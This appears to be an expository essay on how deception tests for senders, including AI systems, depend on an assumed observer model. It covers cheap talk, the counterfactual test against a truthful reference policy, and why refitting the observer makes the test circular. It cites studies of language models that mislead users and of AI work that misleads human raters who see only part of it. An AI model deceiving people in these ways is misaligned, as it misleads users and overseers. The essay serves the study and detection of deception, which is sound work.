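# What a truthful reference policy tells an observer, and how this affects tests for deception

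## Background: how messages get their meaning and what a reference policy is for

One common test for deception compares what a person believes after hearing a statement with what they would have believed had the speaker been truthful. Suppose a seller knows whether a machine is sound or faulty, and the buyer has only the seller's word to go on. The machine is faulty, but the seller says "sound". To apply the test, we need to know what the buyer would have believed had the seller been truthful.

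The answer is often that the machine was faulty. But in either case the buyer cannot see the machine's condition and only hears a word. What a sensible buyer concludes from that word depends on how this seller tends to use it. The comparison therefore rests on some theory of how messages come to carry information, which comes mostly from game theory and the philosophy of language.

The *sender* knows the facts and speaks or acts, and the *observer* (game theorists usually say "receiver") draws conclusions. The *state* is the fact that the sender knows, here the machine's condition. A *message* is anything the sender says or does that the observer can see, so a diploma or a lantern in a tower can be a message too. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state. The seller in this example always calls a sound machine "sound" and calls a faulty one "sound" half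 the time. Before he speaks, the two conditions are equally likely. His policy also covers what he would say about machines he is not offering today.

### Bayes' rule for messages

An observer who knows the sender's policy can reason backwards from the message to the state. The tool for this is Bayes' rule, which Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, a survey of the field, gives in a form equivalent to this one:

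P(θ | m) = P(θ) · σ(m | θ) / Σ P(θ′) · σ(m | θ′)

Here θ is a state and m is a message. The prior P(θ) is the probability that the observer assigns to θ before hearing anything. The policy σ(m | θ) is the probability that the sender sends m when the state is θ. The denominator sums over every possible state θ′, which gives the total probability of hearing m. P(θ | m) is the observer's belief in θ after hearing m.

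With two states, the update is simpler to write in odds. The odds of sound against faulty after a message equal the odds before it multiplied by σ(m | sound) / σ(m | faulty). If a seller says "sound" equally often about both kinds of machine, that ratio is 1 and the buyer learns nothing. The formula doesn't use the message's dictionary meaning, so if the seller said "banana" wherever he now says "sound", and the buyer knew it, every number would stay the same.

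The rule gives no belief after a message that the policy never sends, because the denominator is then zero. If the buyer expects the seller to call every machine sound, "faulty" is an *unreached message*, and a buyer who hears it must interpret it some other way.

The σ in the formula is also the policy that the observer *expects* the sender to follow, which may differ from the one the sender does follow. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), a paper on language models that mislead the people they talk to, distinguishes the two. Its listener updates on an estimate of the speaker's policy. To calculate what the listener will believe, the paper assumes a "naïve" listener, who assigns probability 1 − ε to anything the speaker discloses about a feature. An *observer model* is an assumed rule of this kind, which turns each message into a belief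 about the state.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and equilibrium

Economists derive the observer's expectations from both parties' incentives, which depend first on what the sender loses by sending a message. *Cheap talk* consists of messages that the sender loses nothing by sending and that bind nobody. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model. For example, an engineer might know the right amount to spend on a public project, while a treasurer decides the sum. Both want spending to rise with the need, but the engineer always wants to spend a bit more than the treasurer does.

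Suppose, for example, that the right sum is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10 million, and that the engineer wants 1 million more than the right sum. If the treasurer believed exact figures, the engineer would add a million to each of them, and the treasurer would soon stop believing them. The treasurer can still believe a coarser report. If each party's loss grows with the square of the distance between the sum spent and the sum that party wants, the engineer can credibly report "small" for anything under 3 million and "large" for anything over it. The treasurer then spends 1.5 million after the first report and 6.5 million after the second. An engineer whose true figure is exactly 3 million wants 4 million, which is 2.5 million away from both sums, and so has no reason to prefer either report. Sobel and Crawford proved that the sender in their model always reveals only which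 interval the truth lies in.

In *costly signalling*, the same message costs some senders more than others. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes an employer who cannot tell apart two kinds of worker, one producing 1 unit and the other 2. Schooling doesn't change their output, but each unit of it costs the less productive worker 1 and the more productive worker 1/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. The less productive worker gets no schooling if 2 − y* is less than 1, and the more productive worker gets y* units if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two kinds. If schooling cost both kinds the same, both would get the same amount and the employer could learn nothing from it.

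The cost of schooling only partly determines what it signals, though. An employer whose threshold is 1.2 units of schooling takes 1.3 units as a sign of high productivity, while an employer whose threshold is 1.5 takes the same amount as a sign of low productivity. Spence noted that infinitely many thresholds work.

In both examples, expectations and behaviour sustain each other. Game theorists call this an *equilibrium*, meaning that no player gains by changing their own policy while the others keep theirs, and that the players' beliefs fit the policies played. Spence called the employer's beliefs self-confirming because the workers the employer hires never give it reason to revise them.

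Cheap talk always has at least one equilibrium in which messages convey no information. If the observer ignores every message, the sender does just as well by saying the same thing in every state, which in turn gives the observer no reason to pay attention. Game theorists call this the *babbling equilibrium*, and Sobel points out that it exists even when the two parties want the same thing.

The machine seller's words are cheap talk. If he cared only about making the sale, he would use whichever word sells better for every machine, so his half-honest policy could not be sustained in equilibrium. He must have some other motive for admitting to half of the faulty ones. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) uses an example with the same structure and notes that preferences that sustain it are easy to find. A tester does not need to identify the motive, because the test applies to whatever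 policy the agent has, in equilibrium or not.

### Accepted meaning and meaning in use

In the basic cheap-talk model, a message has no meaning apart from how the players use it. Ordinary words seem different, because "faulty" means faulty even when a liar says it. The *accepted meaning* of a message is its meaning in the shared language, regardless of who uses it or how. Its *meaning in use* is what an observer can infer from it about the state by Bayes' rule, given the policy that produces it.

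The philosopher David Lewis gave the idea that use alone can create meaning its modern form in *Convention* (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) retells his example. A sexton can see whether the British redcoats are staying at home, coming by land or coming by sea, and he hangs zero, one or two lanterns in the belfry to let Paul Revere know which. Two lanterns mean "by sea" because the sexton hangs two when the soldiers come by sea and Revere responds accordingly. The opposite code would have worked equally well, as long as both men used it. Lewis's first, rough definition of a convention generalises this to any regularity in a recurring situation that everyone conforms to, expects the others to conform to, and prefers to conform to provided that the others do.

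Lewis held that a whole language also rests on a convention. In his later account, as described in another entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the members of a community are *truthful* in their language, uttering a sentence only if they believe it is true, and *trusting*, believing what they hear. Lewis remarked in the 1969 book that a man who lies in Welsh is using Welsh but violating its convention. One can therefore read accepted meaning as the result of a community's settled use, which a single deviant speaker does not change. The deviant speaker's own messages still have a meaning in use, and an observer who knows the speaker's habits will rely on that meaning to interpret them.

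A message's accepted meaning can be the opposite of what an observer learns from it. If a seller says that every sound machine is faulty and every faulty one is sound, and the buyer knows this, then every statement is a lie but the buyer always learns the truth. Sobel proves more generally that swapping the messages in any equilibrium of a cheap-talk game, and changing the observer's interpretation to match, gives another equilibrium. He therefore defines a lie by accepted meaning alone, as a message whose accepted meaning is false of the actual state. He defines deception in terms of beliefs, which requires a model of how the observer interprets the sender's messages. A lie can be harmless if the observer knows to expect it, and an honest remark can mislead an observer who draws the wrong inference.

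### The counterfactual deception test

The simplest belief-based test for deception calls a sender deceptive whenever the observer ends up wrong. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) defines "diversionary" deception this way, counting any policy that leads the observer to an inference about the system's goal that is incorrect in any way. This definition lets engineers who want to hide a system's goals check whether they have succeeded, but it doesn't show whether the sender is responsible for the observer's error. Suppose the buyer distrusts all sellers and ignores what they say. A truthful seller calls a faulty machine faulty, and the buyer still thinks it is equally likely to be sound or faulty. The buyer's belief is inaccurate, but the seller is not responsible for that, as Sobel argues about observers whom no message can move.

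Responsibility calls for a comparison with something else the sender could have done. The *reference policy* is the policy whose acts serve as the standard in that comparison, and the *counterfactual deception test* flags an act if it leaves the observer further from the truth than the reference policy's act in the same state would have. In symbols, let θ be the true state, m the message that the sender sent, and r(θ) the message that the reference policy sends in θ. With two states, distance from the truth is simply the probability that the observer puts on the wrong state, so the test flags m when

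(belief in θ after m) < (belief in θ after r(θ)).

With three or more states, one belief can be better than another in one respect and worse in another, and the tester also has to choose a measure of distance. The test clears the truthful seller who faces the distrustful buyer, because his message is the same as the reference message. It also clears a liar who faces that buyer, because the lie, though still a lie, doesn't change what the buyer believes.

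A tester could compare a message with silence, or with any other message the sender might have sent, as Sobel's definition of deception does. The natural first choice of reference policy is the *truthful policy*, which in every state sends the message whose accepted meaning is that state. Following it requires more than avoiding lies, since "the machine is either sound or faulty" is true of every machine and useless to the buyer. The truthful policy is attractive partly because a tester can write it down from the list of states and the shared language, without knowing what the sender wants. An informed sender in a cheap-talk setting could also always have followed it. And it fits the ordinary complaint of people who find they have been deceived, that they would have known better had they heard the truth.

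It is harder to say which policy is honest when the acts are not sentences. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) describes a game in which a defender is either strong or weak and can defend or retreat. An opponent then decides whether to attack. Weakness is rare, so the defender's best policy is always to defend, and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat. The paper compares this with an "honest" policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak, and uses the comparison to identify what the defender intends. If the opponent were sure not to attack, the defender would be content with the honest policy, so its reason for always defending must be to prevent an attack. But retreating has no accepted meaning in any language, and the second policy counts as honest only because the paper stipulates which act stands for which state.

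Truthful messages do not by themselves produce true beliefs, even when the words are plain and the truthful policy is obvious. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) studies senders who incur a penalty for misreporting but exaggerate anyway, such as stock analysts whose firms do business with the companies they rate. Their observers expect the exaggeration and discount every claim, so a sender who told the plain truth would leave them with too low an estimate. An observer who expected the truth would take the same claim at its accepted meaning and get the state right. The counterfactual test therefore yields a result only once someone has assumed how the observer reads messages under both the actual and the truthful policy, and the test's definition does not specify which assumption to make.

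## Working out what a truthful policy's messages tell an observer

Bayes' rule turns the policy that an observer expects into a belief for each message. The sender's real policy determines only which messages the observer hears, and how often. One can therefore work out what a truthful policy conveys to a given observer in five steps:

1. List the states and the prior probability of each.
2. Write the actual policy and the truthful policy as tables that give the probability of each message in each state.
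3. Write the same kind of table for the policy that the observer expects, which may match the actual policy, the truthful policy or neither.
4. Apply Bayes' rule to the expected policy to get a belief for each message.
5. Look up which message the speaker's own policy sends in each state, and read off the belief that goes with that message.

For the machine example, the two policies are:

| Machine's condition | Actual seller | Truthful seller |
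|---|---|---|
| Sound | always "sound" | always "sound" |
| Faulty | "sound" half the time, "faulty" half the time | always "faulty" |

Suppose a buyer expects the actual seller. The chance that a machine is sound and the seller calls it "sound" is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. The chance that it is faulty and he calls it "sound" is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The buyer therefore hears "sound" with probability 3/4, and after hearing it believes the machine is sound with probability (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3. The seller says "faulty" only about faulty machines, so after that word the probability is 0. For a buyer who expects the truthful seller, the same calculation gives 1 after "sound" and 0 after "faulty".

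Either seller can speak to either buyer, which makes four cases. The last three columns give the buyer's probability that the machine is sound.

| Who speaks | Whom the buyer expects | When the machine is sound | When the machine is faulty | Average over all machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual seller | Actual seller | 2/3 | 2/3 half the time, 0 half the time | 1/2 |
| Actual seller | Truthful seller | 1 | 1 half the time, 0 half the time | 3/4 |
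| Truthful seller | Actual seller | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Truthful seller | Truthful seller | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The buyer always learns the truth only when the seller is truthful and the buyer expects a truthful seller. Sobel states the general result that if the sender tells the whole truth and the observer is rational, the observer's beliefs are accurate. By "rational" he means that the observer's beliefs follow by Bayes' rule from the policy the sender actually uses, so his result doesn't cover a truthful seller whose buyer expects half-lies. After hearing a true statement about a sound machine, that buyer still sees a one in three chance that it is faulty, because the buyer has reasoned correctly from a wrong expectation.

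The averages in the last column are a check on the calculation. Half of all machines are sound, and a buyer with the right expectation of the seller also averages 1/2, because the upward and downward updates cancel out. A buyer who trusts the half-honest seller is too optimistic, averaging 3/4, and a buyer who suspects the truthful seller is too pessimistic, averaging 1/3. If the average belief of a tester's simulated observer over many cases differs from the prior, the observer expects a different policy from the one producing the messages.

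Averaging accuracy over many machines requires more care, because the result depends on the measure of accuracy. When the actual seller speaks, the buyer who expects half-lies puts an average probability of 2/3 on the machine's true condition, while the buyer who expects the truth puts 3/4 on it. The gullible buyer scores higher only because this measure rewards overconfidence. If the tester instead squares the probability that each buyer puts on the wrong condition, the average error is 1/6 for the suspicious buyer and 1/4 for the gullible one. Both measures rank two beliefs about a single machine the same way, so the choice between them matters only when the tester adds up results over many machines.

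### Truths that the observer discounts

A buyer who hears a true "sound" but becomes only 2/3 confident that the machine is sound is *discounting* the message. The size of the discount depends on the fraction q of faulty machines that the buyer expects the seller to call "sound". After hearing "sound", the buyer's belief that the machine is sound is 1 / (1 + q). This is about 0.91 if the buyer expects the seller to lie about one faulty machine in ten, and 1/2 if the buyer expects lies about all of them, in which case the message has no effect.

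The buyer's prior matters too. Suppose that only one machine in ten is sound, and that the buyer expects sellers of faulty machines to say "sound" half the time. After a true "sound", the buyer's belief that the machine is sound rises only from 1/10 to 2/11, so the buyer still thinks it is probably faulty. A truthful seller can't send a stronger message, because "sound" is the only one that favours him.

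The discount also applies only to the message "sound". The buyer expects a lying seller to call faulty machines sound, never to call sound machines faulty, and so fully believes the message "faulty". Even a truthful seller therefore has trouble convincing a suspicious buyer that a machine is sound.

An honest referee can be misread in the same way as an honest stock analyst in Kartik's model. If readers take "excellent" to mean good, they will take the referee's honest "good" to mean mediocre.

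### Truths that the observer inverts

Now suppose the buyer expects the seller to say "sound" only of faulty machines and "faulty" only of sound ones. By Bayes' rule, the buyer's belief that the machine is sound is 0 after "sound" and 1 after "faulty". A truthful seller would always leave this buyer certain of the wrong answer. The buyer's average belief would still be 1/2, so the check against the prior would not reveal the problem.

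Inversion can also be partial. If the buyer expects the seller to say "sound" for a quarter of the sound machines and three quarters of the faulty ones, a true "sound" lowers his belief that the machine is sound from 1/2 to 1/4. In general, a message counts against its accepted meaning whenever the observer thinks the sender is more likely to send it when it is false. Ordinary distrust, such as thinking that the seller talks at random, only leads the buyer to ignore him. To invert the seller's words, the buyer must think that the seller knows the truth and tends to say the opposite.

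In *On Lying*, Augustine of Hippo (354–430) describes a hearer of this kind. Two speakers know that there are robbers on a certain road, and each speaks to someone who thinks he is a liar and will believe the opposite of what he says. One speaker, a friend, wants to keep the hearer safe, so he says that there are no robbers. The hearer concludes that there are, and stays away. The other speaker, an enemy, truthfully says that there are robbers. The hearer concludes that the road is safe, takes it and runs into the robbers.

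For Augustine, whether the friend or the enemy lied depends on how lying is defined. The friend lied if lying means wanting to say something false, and the enemy lied if it means speaking with the will to deceive. Both lied if a will to any falsity is enough, because the friend wanted his words to be false and the enemy wanted the hearer's belief to be false. Neither lied if lying requires saying something false in order to deceive. Augustine has no doubt that the enemy did wrong, though, and he says that the friend may even have done good.

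The procedure gives the hearer's beliefs without settling any of this. The state is "robbers", and the hearer expects the speaker to swap the words, so the hearer assigns robbers a probability of 0 after the true message and 1 after the false one. The enemy says what a truthful policy would say, so a counterfactual test that uses that policy as its reference and this hearer as its observer would classify him as not deceptive.

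A joke in Sigmund Freud's *Wit and Its Relation to the Unconscious* (1905) adds further layers of suspicion. Two Jews meet on a train at a station in Galicia, and one asks where the other is going. "To Cracow," he answers. The first man calls him a liar and complains that the other man said Cracow to make him think of Lemberg, when he really is going to Cracow.

The questioner ends up with the right belief but complains about what the other man hoped he would believe. With only two destinations, each new layer of suspicion reverses the meaning of the answer. A trusting hearer takes "Cracow" to mean Cracow, and one who expects a simple lie takes it to mean Lemberg. A hearer who expects the speaker to have foreseen that suspicion takes it to mean Cracow again. The questioner thinks the traveller's policy is to say "Cracow" when going to Cracow and "Lemberg" when going to Lemberg. Written as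 a table of destinations and answers, this policy is identical to the truthful one, because the table doesn't include motive.

Freud thought the joke raised the serious question of whether a speaker is truthful if he describes things as they are without caring how his hearers will interpret him, or whether truthfulness requires giving them an exact picture of what is in his own mind. Sobel's definition of deception similarly evaluates a message by how the sender believes the observer will interpret it. By that standard, the traveller was deceptive if he expected the questioner to think he was going to Lemberg, even though the questioner didn't.

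The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) retells the Pinsk and Minsk joke and uses the term *double bluff* for a true statement that the speaker wants the hearer to disbelieve. It distinguishes this from a *palter*, where the speaker wants the hearer to believe a true statement and draw a false conclusion from it. In its example of a palter, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that he has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, but she had a date with him the night before.

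John expects a policy under which someone who had seen Valentino would say so, and only someone who hadn't would answer by mentioning his illness. Given that expectation, he applies Bayes' rule to Mary's true remark and reaches a false belief. Under the truthful policy, however, Mary would have said "yes". Sobel notes that experimenters have also produced palters in the laboratory. The double bluff is harder for a tester, because its words are the same ones the truthful policy would send.

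### Truths that the observer never expected to hear

Suppose a buyer expects the seller to call every machine sound, but the seller says "faulty", an unreached message because the expected policy never sends it. Most people would expect the buyer to take it as an admission that the machine is faulty. That conclusion is sensible, but it rests on the word's accepted meaning, not on the policy the buyer expected.

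Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026) make this gap explicit in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*. They call the set of policies under which every message has some chance of being sent the "Bayes-defined region". Bayes' rule fixes every belief for a policy in this region, but for a policy outside it, the standard definition of equilibrium that they use allows any belief after a message that is never sent. They call the question of which of these beliefs are rational a central issue in research on signalling games.

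One way to fill the gap is to assume that the sender occasionally makes mistakes. If the seller means to call every machine sound, he might still say "faulty" by mistake about a small fraction a of sound machines and a small fraction b of faulty ones. Every message can then occur, and the observer's belief that the machine is sound after "faulty" is a / (a + b). If the two mistakes are equally common, the belief is 1/2. If the seller makes the mistake ten times as often with faulty machines, it is 1/11. The belief depends only on the ratio of a to b, however small both are, and the observer may never have seen either mistake.

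*The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) uses a condition of this kind for trades in which a price can reveal what the proposer knows about an asset. The beliefs that the other party would form after seeing a price that nobody quotes must come from Bayes' rule applied to a sequence of slightly disturbed policies, and the sequence must be the same whatever private information that party has. This keeps the beliefs consistent with one another, but someone still has to choose the disturbance. The choice also affects behaviour, because whether anyone quotes an unusual price depends partly on how the other party would interpret it. Likewise, a seller who expects an admission to be ignored has little reason to make one.

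Artificial agents that learn by trial and error make mistakes of this sort on purpose, to find out whether unfamiliar acts work. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how this affects a teammate's beliefs. An agent takes a random act with probability ε and its preferred act otherwise. An act that the agent would never prefer can then arise only at random, with the same probability in every state, so a teammate who sees it keeps its prior beliefs. The randomness also makes other acts less informative. If a truthful seller picks one of his two words at random a tenth of the time, a buyer who hears "sound" should be 95% confident that it is true, instead of certain. Hu and Foerster's remedy was to show teammates, during training, both the act that an agent took and the act that it would have taken without the randomness.

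The gap has caused real programs to fail. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) aimed to predict what human players would do in *Hanabi*, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints. An earlier search method required the program to update its beliefs exactly, on the assumption that its partner followed a policy trained to imitate the average player. If a real player made a move that this policy never makes, no possible hand was consistent with the move, and the search stopped. The paper replaced the exact calculation with a neural network trained to estimate beliefs from games played by the imitation policy. The network gives some answer after any move, but after a move that never occurred in those games, its answer depends on how it happens to generalise.

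A truthful message therefore has a definite effect on a Bayesian observer only if the expected policy sends that message in at least one state that the observer thinks possible. The calculation works for the half-honest seller, who admits to some faults, but fails for a seller who lies more and never admits to any. It can also fail for a buyer who expects the truth. The truthful policy uses one message for each state, so if the actual seller says something else, such as that the machine "had one careful owner", this buyer can't use Bayes' rule to interpret it.

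### The public belief update

With more states and longer exchanges, the tables become too large to write out by hand, but the calculation has the same form. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019) built a Hanabi program around this calculation in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. A hint identifies all the cards of one colour or one rank in a partner's hand, so it is always true. Hints are limited, so players must convey as much as they can with each one.

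The program keeps a *public belief*, which is a probability distribution over everything that some players can see and others can't, based only on what all of them have seen. Because it uses nothing private, every player can compute it and get the same answer. Before each move, the program selects a *partial policy*, which assigns an act to every private observation that the player might have. The player looks up their own observation and acts accordingly. Everyone then updates the public belief:

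new belief in f ∝ (old belief in f) if π̂(f) = u, and 0 otherwise

Here f is a possible private observation, u is the act that everyone saw, and π̂ is the partial policy. The symbol ∝ means the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. The players rule out every observation that would have led to a different act and keep the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

A partial policy never randomises, but choosing between partial policies at random can reproduce the machine seller's habit of lying half the time when the machine is faulty. Suppose he tosses a coin before seeing the machine. On heads he will tell the truth, and on tails he will say "sound" whatever he finds. After hearing "sound", a buyer who sees the coin gives the machine a probability of 1 of being sound if it landed heads, and 1/2 if it landed tails. A buyer who doesn't see the coin must average over the two cases. "Sound"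 is twice as likely on tails as on heads, so this buyer gives tails a probability of 2/3 and heads 1/3. The probability that the machine is sound is then 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3, as before. Foerster and colleagues' players are like the buyer who sees the coin, because they share the random numbers that select each partial policy.

The update depends on the whole of π̂, including what the player would have done with observations they did not have, which Foerster and colleagues call "counterfactual actions". In the machine example, the truthful seller, the half-honest seller and the seller who never admits a fault all say "sound" when the machine is sound. After hearing "sound", a buyer who expects the truthful seller assigns probability 1 to the machine being sound, one who expects the half-honest seller assigns 2/3, and one who expects the seller who never admits a fault assigns 1/2. These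 probabilities differ only because the sellers would have said different things about a faulty machine.

Two-player Hanabi starts with about 6.2 × 10¹³ possible pairs of hands, so the program estimates the update by sampling. It draws possible hands from the current belief, works out what the partial policy would have done with each, and keeps those that match the observed action. The researchers used 3,000 sampled hands per update in training and 20,000 in the final tests. They also treated the cards as approximately independent, which makes the beliefs manageable but inexact.

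Even so, the program scored an average of 24.17 out of 25 and developed conventions that aren't in the game's rules. After a hint of "red" or "yellow", the partner played their newest card next more than 80% of the time. The hint's meaning in use is therefore that the newest card is safe to play, although its accepted meaning is only that certain cards are red or yellow. Foerster and colleagues compared the program's beliefs with the real hands and estimated that about 40% of the information came from conventions rather than from the literal content of hints and card counting. A newcomer who hinted "red" simply to report the colour would be telling the truth, but might lead a partner used to this convention to play the wrong card.

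All of this works because the players know one another's policies. Later Hanabi programs that learn their beliefs from examples have the same requirement. *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (2023) trains a separate belief model for each policy it studies, and each model predicts a player's hidden cards assuming the players have followed that policy so far. A tester who has such a model for an agent's actual policy can use it to predict how an observer who expects that policy would interpret a truthful message. The tester needs a separate model for the truthful policy to predict what the message would tell an observer who expects the truth.

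## Why the test becomes circular

The counterfactual test compares beliefs, so a tester might also choose the reference policy by its effect on beliefs, using whichever policy leaves the observer closest to the truth. The test would then cover acts that have no accepted meaning, such as a retreat. It would also count Augustine's enemy as deceptive, since he told the truth about the robbers because he knew the hearer would believe the opposite.

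To find that policy, though, the tester has to know what the observer concludes from each message, and this depends on the policy that the observer expects. Suppose the observer expects the reference policy itself. Then the reference policy r and the observer's beliefs B have to meet two conditions at once:

- In each state θ, r sends a message m that makes B(θ | m) as high as possible.
- B follows from r by Bayes' rule.

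Each of the two conditions above presupposes the answer to the other, and together they have many solutions, most of which no one would call truthful. Circular definitions don't always have this problem. The equation x = x/2 + 1 also defines x in terms of itself, but its only solution is 2.

Zack M. Davis describes a version of the problem in the forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*. Someone teaching a child the word "dog" points to a dog four times out of five and to a tree the fifth time. The child could conclude that "dog" means dog and that the teacher lies one time in five. But if a word means whatever it shows about the world, "dog" means "a dog with probability 0.8 and a tree with probability 0.2", and the teacher never lies. The machine seller's "sound" can likewise be read as false one time in three, or as a correct use of a word that means "two chances in three of being sound".

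### Equilibria with the words swapped

Requiring the policy to be part of an equilibrium doesn't narrow the choice enough. Sobel showed that swapping the messages of a cheap-talk equilibrium gives another equilibrium. After the swap, every state still leads to the same belief and action, so nobody has a new reason to change policy.

He then shows that any equilibrium in which the observer's action varies with the message has a counterpart in which the sender lies in at least one state. Each action follows each state just as often in one equilibrium as in the other, so a tester who sees only the states and the observer's actions can't tell whether the sender was truthful. Blume (2022), in *Meaning in Communication Games*, concludes from the same kind of relabelling that equilibrium doesn't determine what any message means.

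Sobel identifies games for which one can always specify a language that makes telling the whole truth an equilibrium. Roughly, they are games in which the sender would prefer a different message in each state if the receiver were going to learn the state whatever the sender said. But the language has to be derived from the equilibrium, by defining whatever message the sender sends in state θ to mean θ. If the language already exists, as English does, Sobel's result doesn't guarantee a truthful equilibrium.

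A tester who defined words this way could count almost any sender as honest. Sobel notes that when a sender randomises, it's enough for the language to have a word for every probability distribution over the states. The tester could then say that the machine seller's "sound" means "sound with probability 2/3" and that his "faulty" means "certainly faulty". The seller would be telling the truth about every machine without changing what he says.

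According to Sobel, two people who share a language will use it in the ordinary way only if they agree on what the words mean, have accurate expectations of each other's behaviour, and use the words in the accepted way. In cheap talk, the first two conditions don't imply the third. Recomputing an observer's beliefs to fit the sender's policy makes the observer's expectations accurate, but it doesn't establish the other two conditions.

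### Repeating the calculation until it settles

A tester might still hope to reach the right reference policy by successive approximation. The procedure would be:

1. Start with some observer, which means a belief for each message.
2. Find the policy that misleads this observer least.
3. Recompute the observer's beliefs by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the observer now expects that policy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

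A *refitted observer* is one whose beliefs the tester recomputes in this way for each new policy. Step 2 is easy in the machine example. For a sound machine, the least misleading word is the one that leaves the buyer more confident that the machine is sound, and for a faulty machine it is the other word. The table shows the results for three buyers. Each pair of numbers gives the buyer's probability that the machine is sound after the word "sound" and after the word "faulty".

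| Whom the buyer expects at the start | Starting beliefs | Least misleading policy | Refitted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual seller | 2/3 and 0 | Truthful | 1 and 0 |
| A seller who says "sound" of a quarter of sound machines and three quarters of faulty ones | 1/4 and 3/4 | Inverted: "faulty" of every sound machine, "sound" of every faulty one | 0 and 1 |
| A seller who talks at random | 1/2 and 1/2 | All policies tie; suppose the tester picks a coin toss | 1/2 and 1/2 |

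All three calculations settle after one round, each on a different result. The truthful code and the inverted code are equally good by the tester's standard, because a buyer who expects either one always learns the machine's condition. A very small difference at the start decides between them. A buyer who starts at 0.51 after "sound" and 0.49 after "faulty" ends up with the truthful code, and reversing those numbers leads to the inverted one.

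Babbling is less stable, since the calculation stays there only if the tester breaks the tie with a policy that treats sound and faulty machines alike. If the tester picks "always say 'sound'" instead of a coin toss, "faulty" becomes an unreached message, and the tester has to assume how the buyer would interpret it. If the buyer would take it as an admission, the next round produces the truthful code. If the buyer would take it as proof of soundness, the next round produces the inverted code. The calculation stays at babbling only if the tester assumes that the buyer would ignore the word.

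The number of resting points grows quickly with the number of states. When there are as many words as states, every one-to-one pairing of words with states is a resting point, and there are 6 such pairings for three states and more than 3.6 million for ten. The procedure mostly returns the tester's initial assumption about the observer in a more extreme form.

Blume uses a similar loop, but to predict what a self-interested sender will say. His loop starts with an observer who takes every message at its accepted meaning. The sender and observer then take turns choosing the policy that serves them best. He starts with literal interpretation so that the shared language affects the prediction, but this doesn't guarantee that the sender's final policy will be truthful.

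In one of his examples, the sender is equally likely to be of type 1 or type 2, and the observer can take an action suited to type 1, an action suited to type 2, or a safe action. A message asks for one of the three. Type 1 wants the action suited to it, while type 2 would rather have the safe action than be identified. The loop runs as follows:

- The observer starts by granting every request, so type 1 asks for its own action and type 2 asks for the safe one.
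- The observer works out that only type 2 asks for the safe action, and so responds to that request with the action suited to type 2.
- Type 2 likes this least of all and switches to type 1's request.
- The observer can no longer tell the two types apart and takes the safe action.

The loop stops there. Both types send the same message, and the observer learns nothing from it. If a tester chose a reference policy with this kind of loop, the standard of honesty in this game would be a policy that conveys no information.

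### Flags on true statements

Suppose the tester uses the truthful policy as the reference instead of searching for one, but still refits the observer to whichever policy is under examination. The actual seller has a sound machine and says "sound". A buyer who expects the actual seller's policy assigns probability 2/3 to the machine being sound. A buyer refitted to the truthful seller hears the same word and assigns probability 1. Since 2/3 is less than 1, the test flags the actual seller, even though his statement was true and the truthful policy would have used the same word.

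The seller couldn't have avoided the flag by calling this machine faulty, because that would have lowered the buyer's belief that it was sound to 0. He could avoid it only by changing what he says about other machines. Out of 100 machines, the test flags him on all 50 sound ones and on the 25 faulty ones that he calls sound, so two thirds of the flagged statements are true.

A threshold for ignoring small shortfalls helps only with sellers who seldom lie. Suppose the seller calls a fraction q of faulty machines "sound". After a true "sound", the buyer's belief in the machine's real condition is q / (1 + q) below the reference, and after a false "sound" it is 1 / (1 + q) below. For a seller who lies about one faulty machine in ten, these shortfalls are about 0.09 and 0.91, and any threshold between them separates the truths from the lies. For the actual seller they are 1/3 and 2/3. For a seller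 who calls every machine sound, both are 1/2, so no threshold separates his true statements from his false ones.

The test is supposed to identify deceptive acts, though one can defend the flags as a judgment of the seller's whole policy. Buyers discount his true statements because he lies, and the shortfall of 1/3 correctly measures what an honest buyer of a sound machine loses because of the seller's reputation. The belief of 1 also requires the buyer to know that a truthful seller has replaced the actual one, and changing what the seller says about one machine could not bring that about.

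### Averages that hide every lie

A tester who cares about policies more than single acts might average the buyer's errors over many machines. A natural measure is the *signed error*, which is the probability the buyer assigns to the machine being sound, minus 1 if it is sound or 0 if it is faulty. A positive average would mean that the seller leaves buyers too optimistic.

With a refitted observer, this average is zero for every policy. The probability of hearing m, multiplied by the belief in θ after m, is just the probability that the state is θ and the sender says m. Adding this up over all messages gives

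Σ P(m) · P(θ | m) = Σ P(θ) · σ(m | θ) = P(θ)

The average belief therefore equals the prior, whatever the policy σ. With the actual seller, the buyer's belief that a machine is sound is 1/3 too low for the half of the machines that are sound, and 2/3 too high for the quarter that are faulty but that the seller calls sound. Weighted by these shares, the two errors cancel. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a parallel result for people who rate an AI system's work without seeing all of it. Their result assumes that the raters know the system's policy, which they call unrealistic.

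Squaring the errors before averaging them stops them from cancelling, but it creates other ties:

| Seller's policy | Average signed error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0 | 0 |
| Inverted | 0 | 0 |
| Actual: calls half of the faulty machines "sound" | 0 | 1/6 |
| Says nothing about two machines in three, chosen at random, and tells the truth about the rest | 0 | 1/6 |
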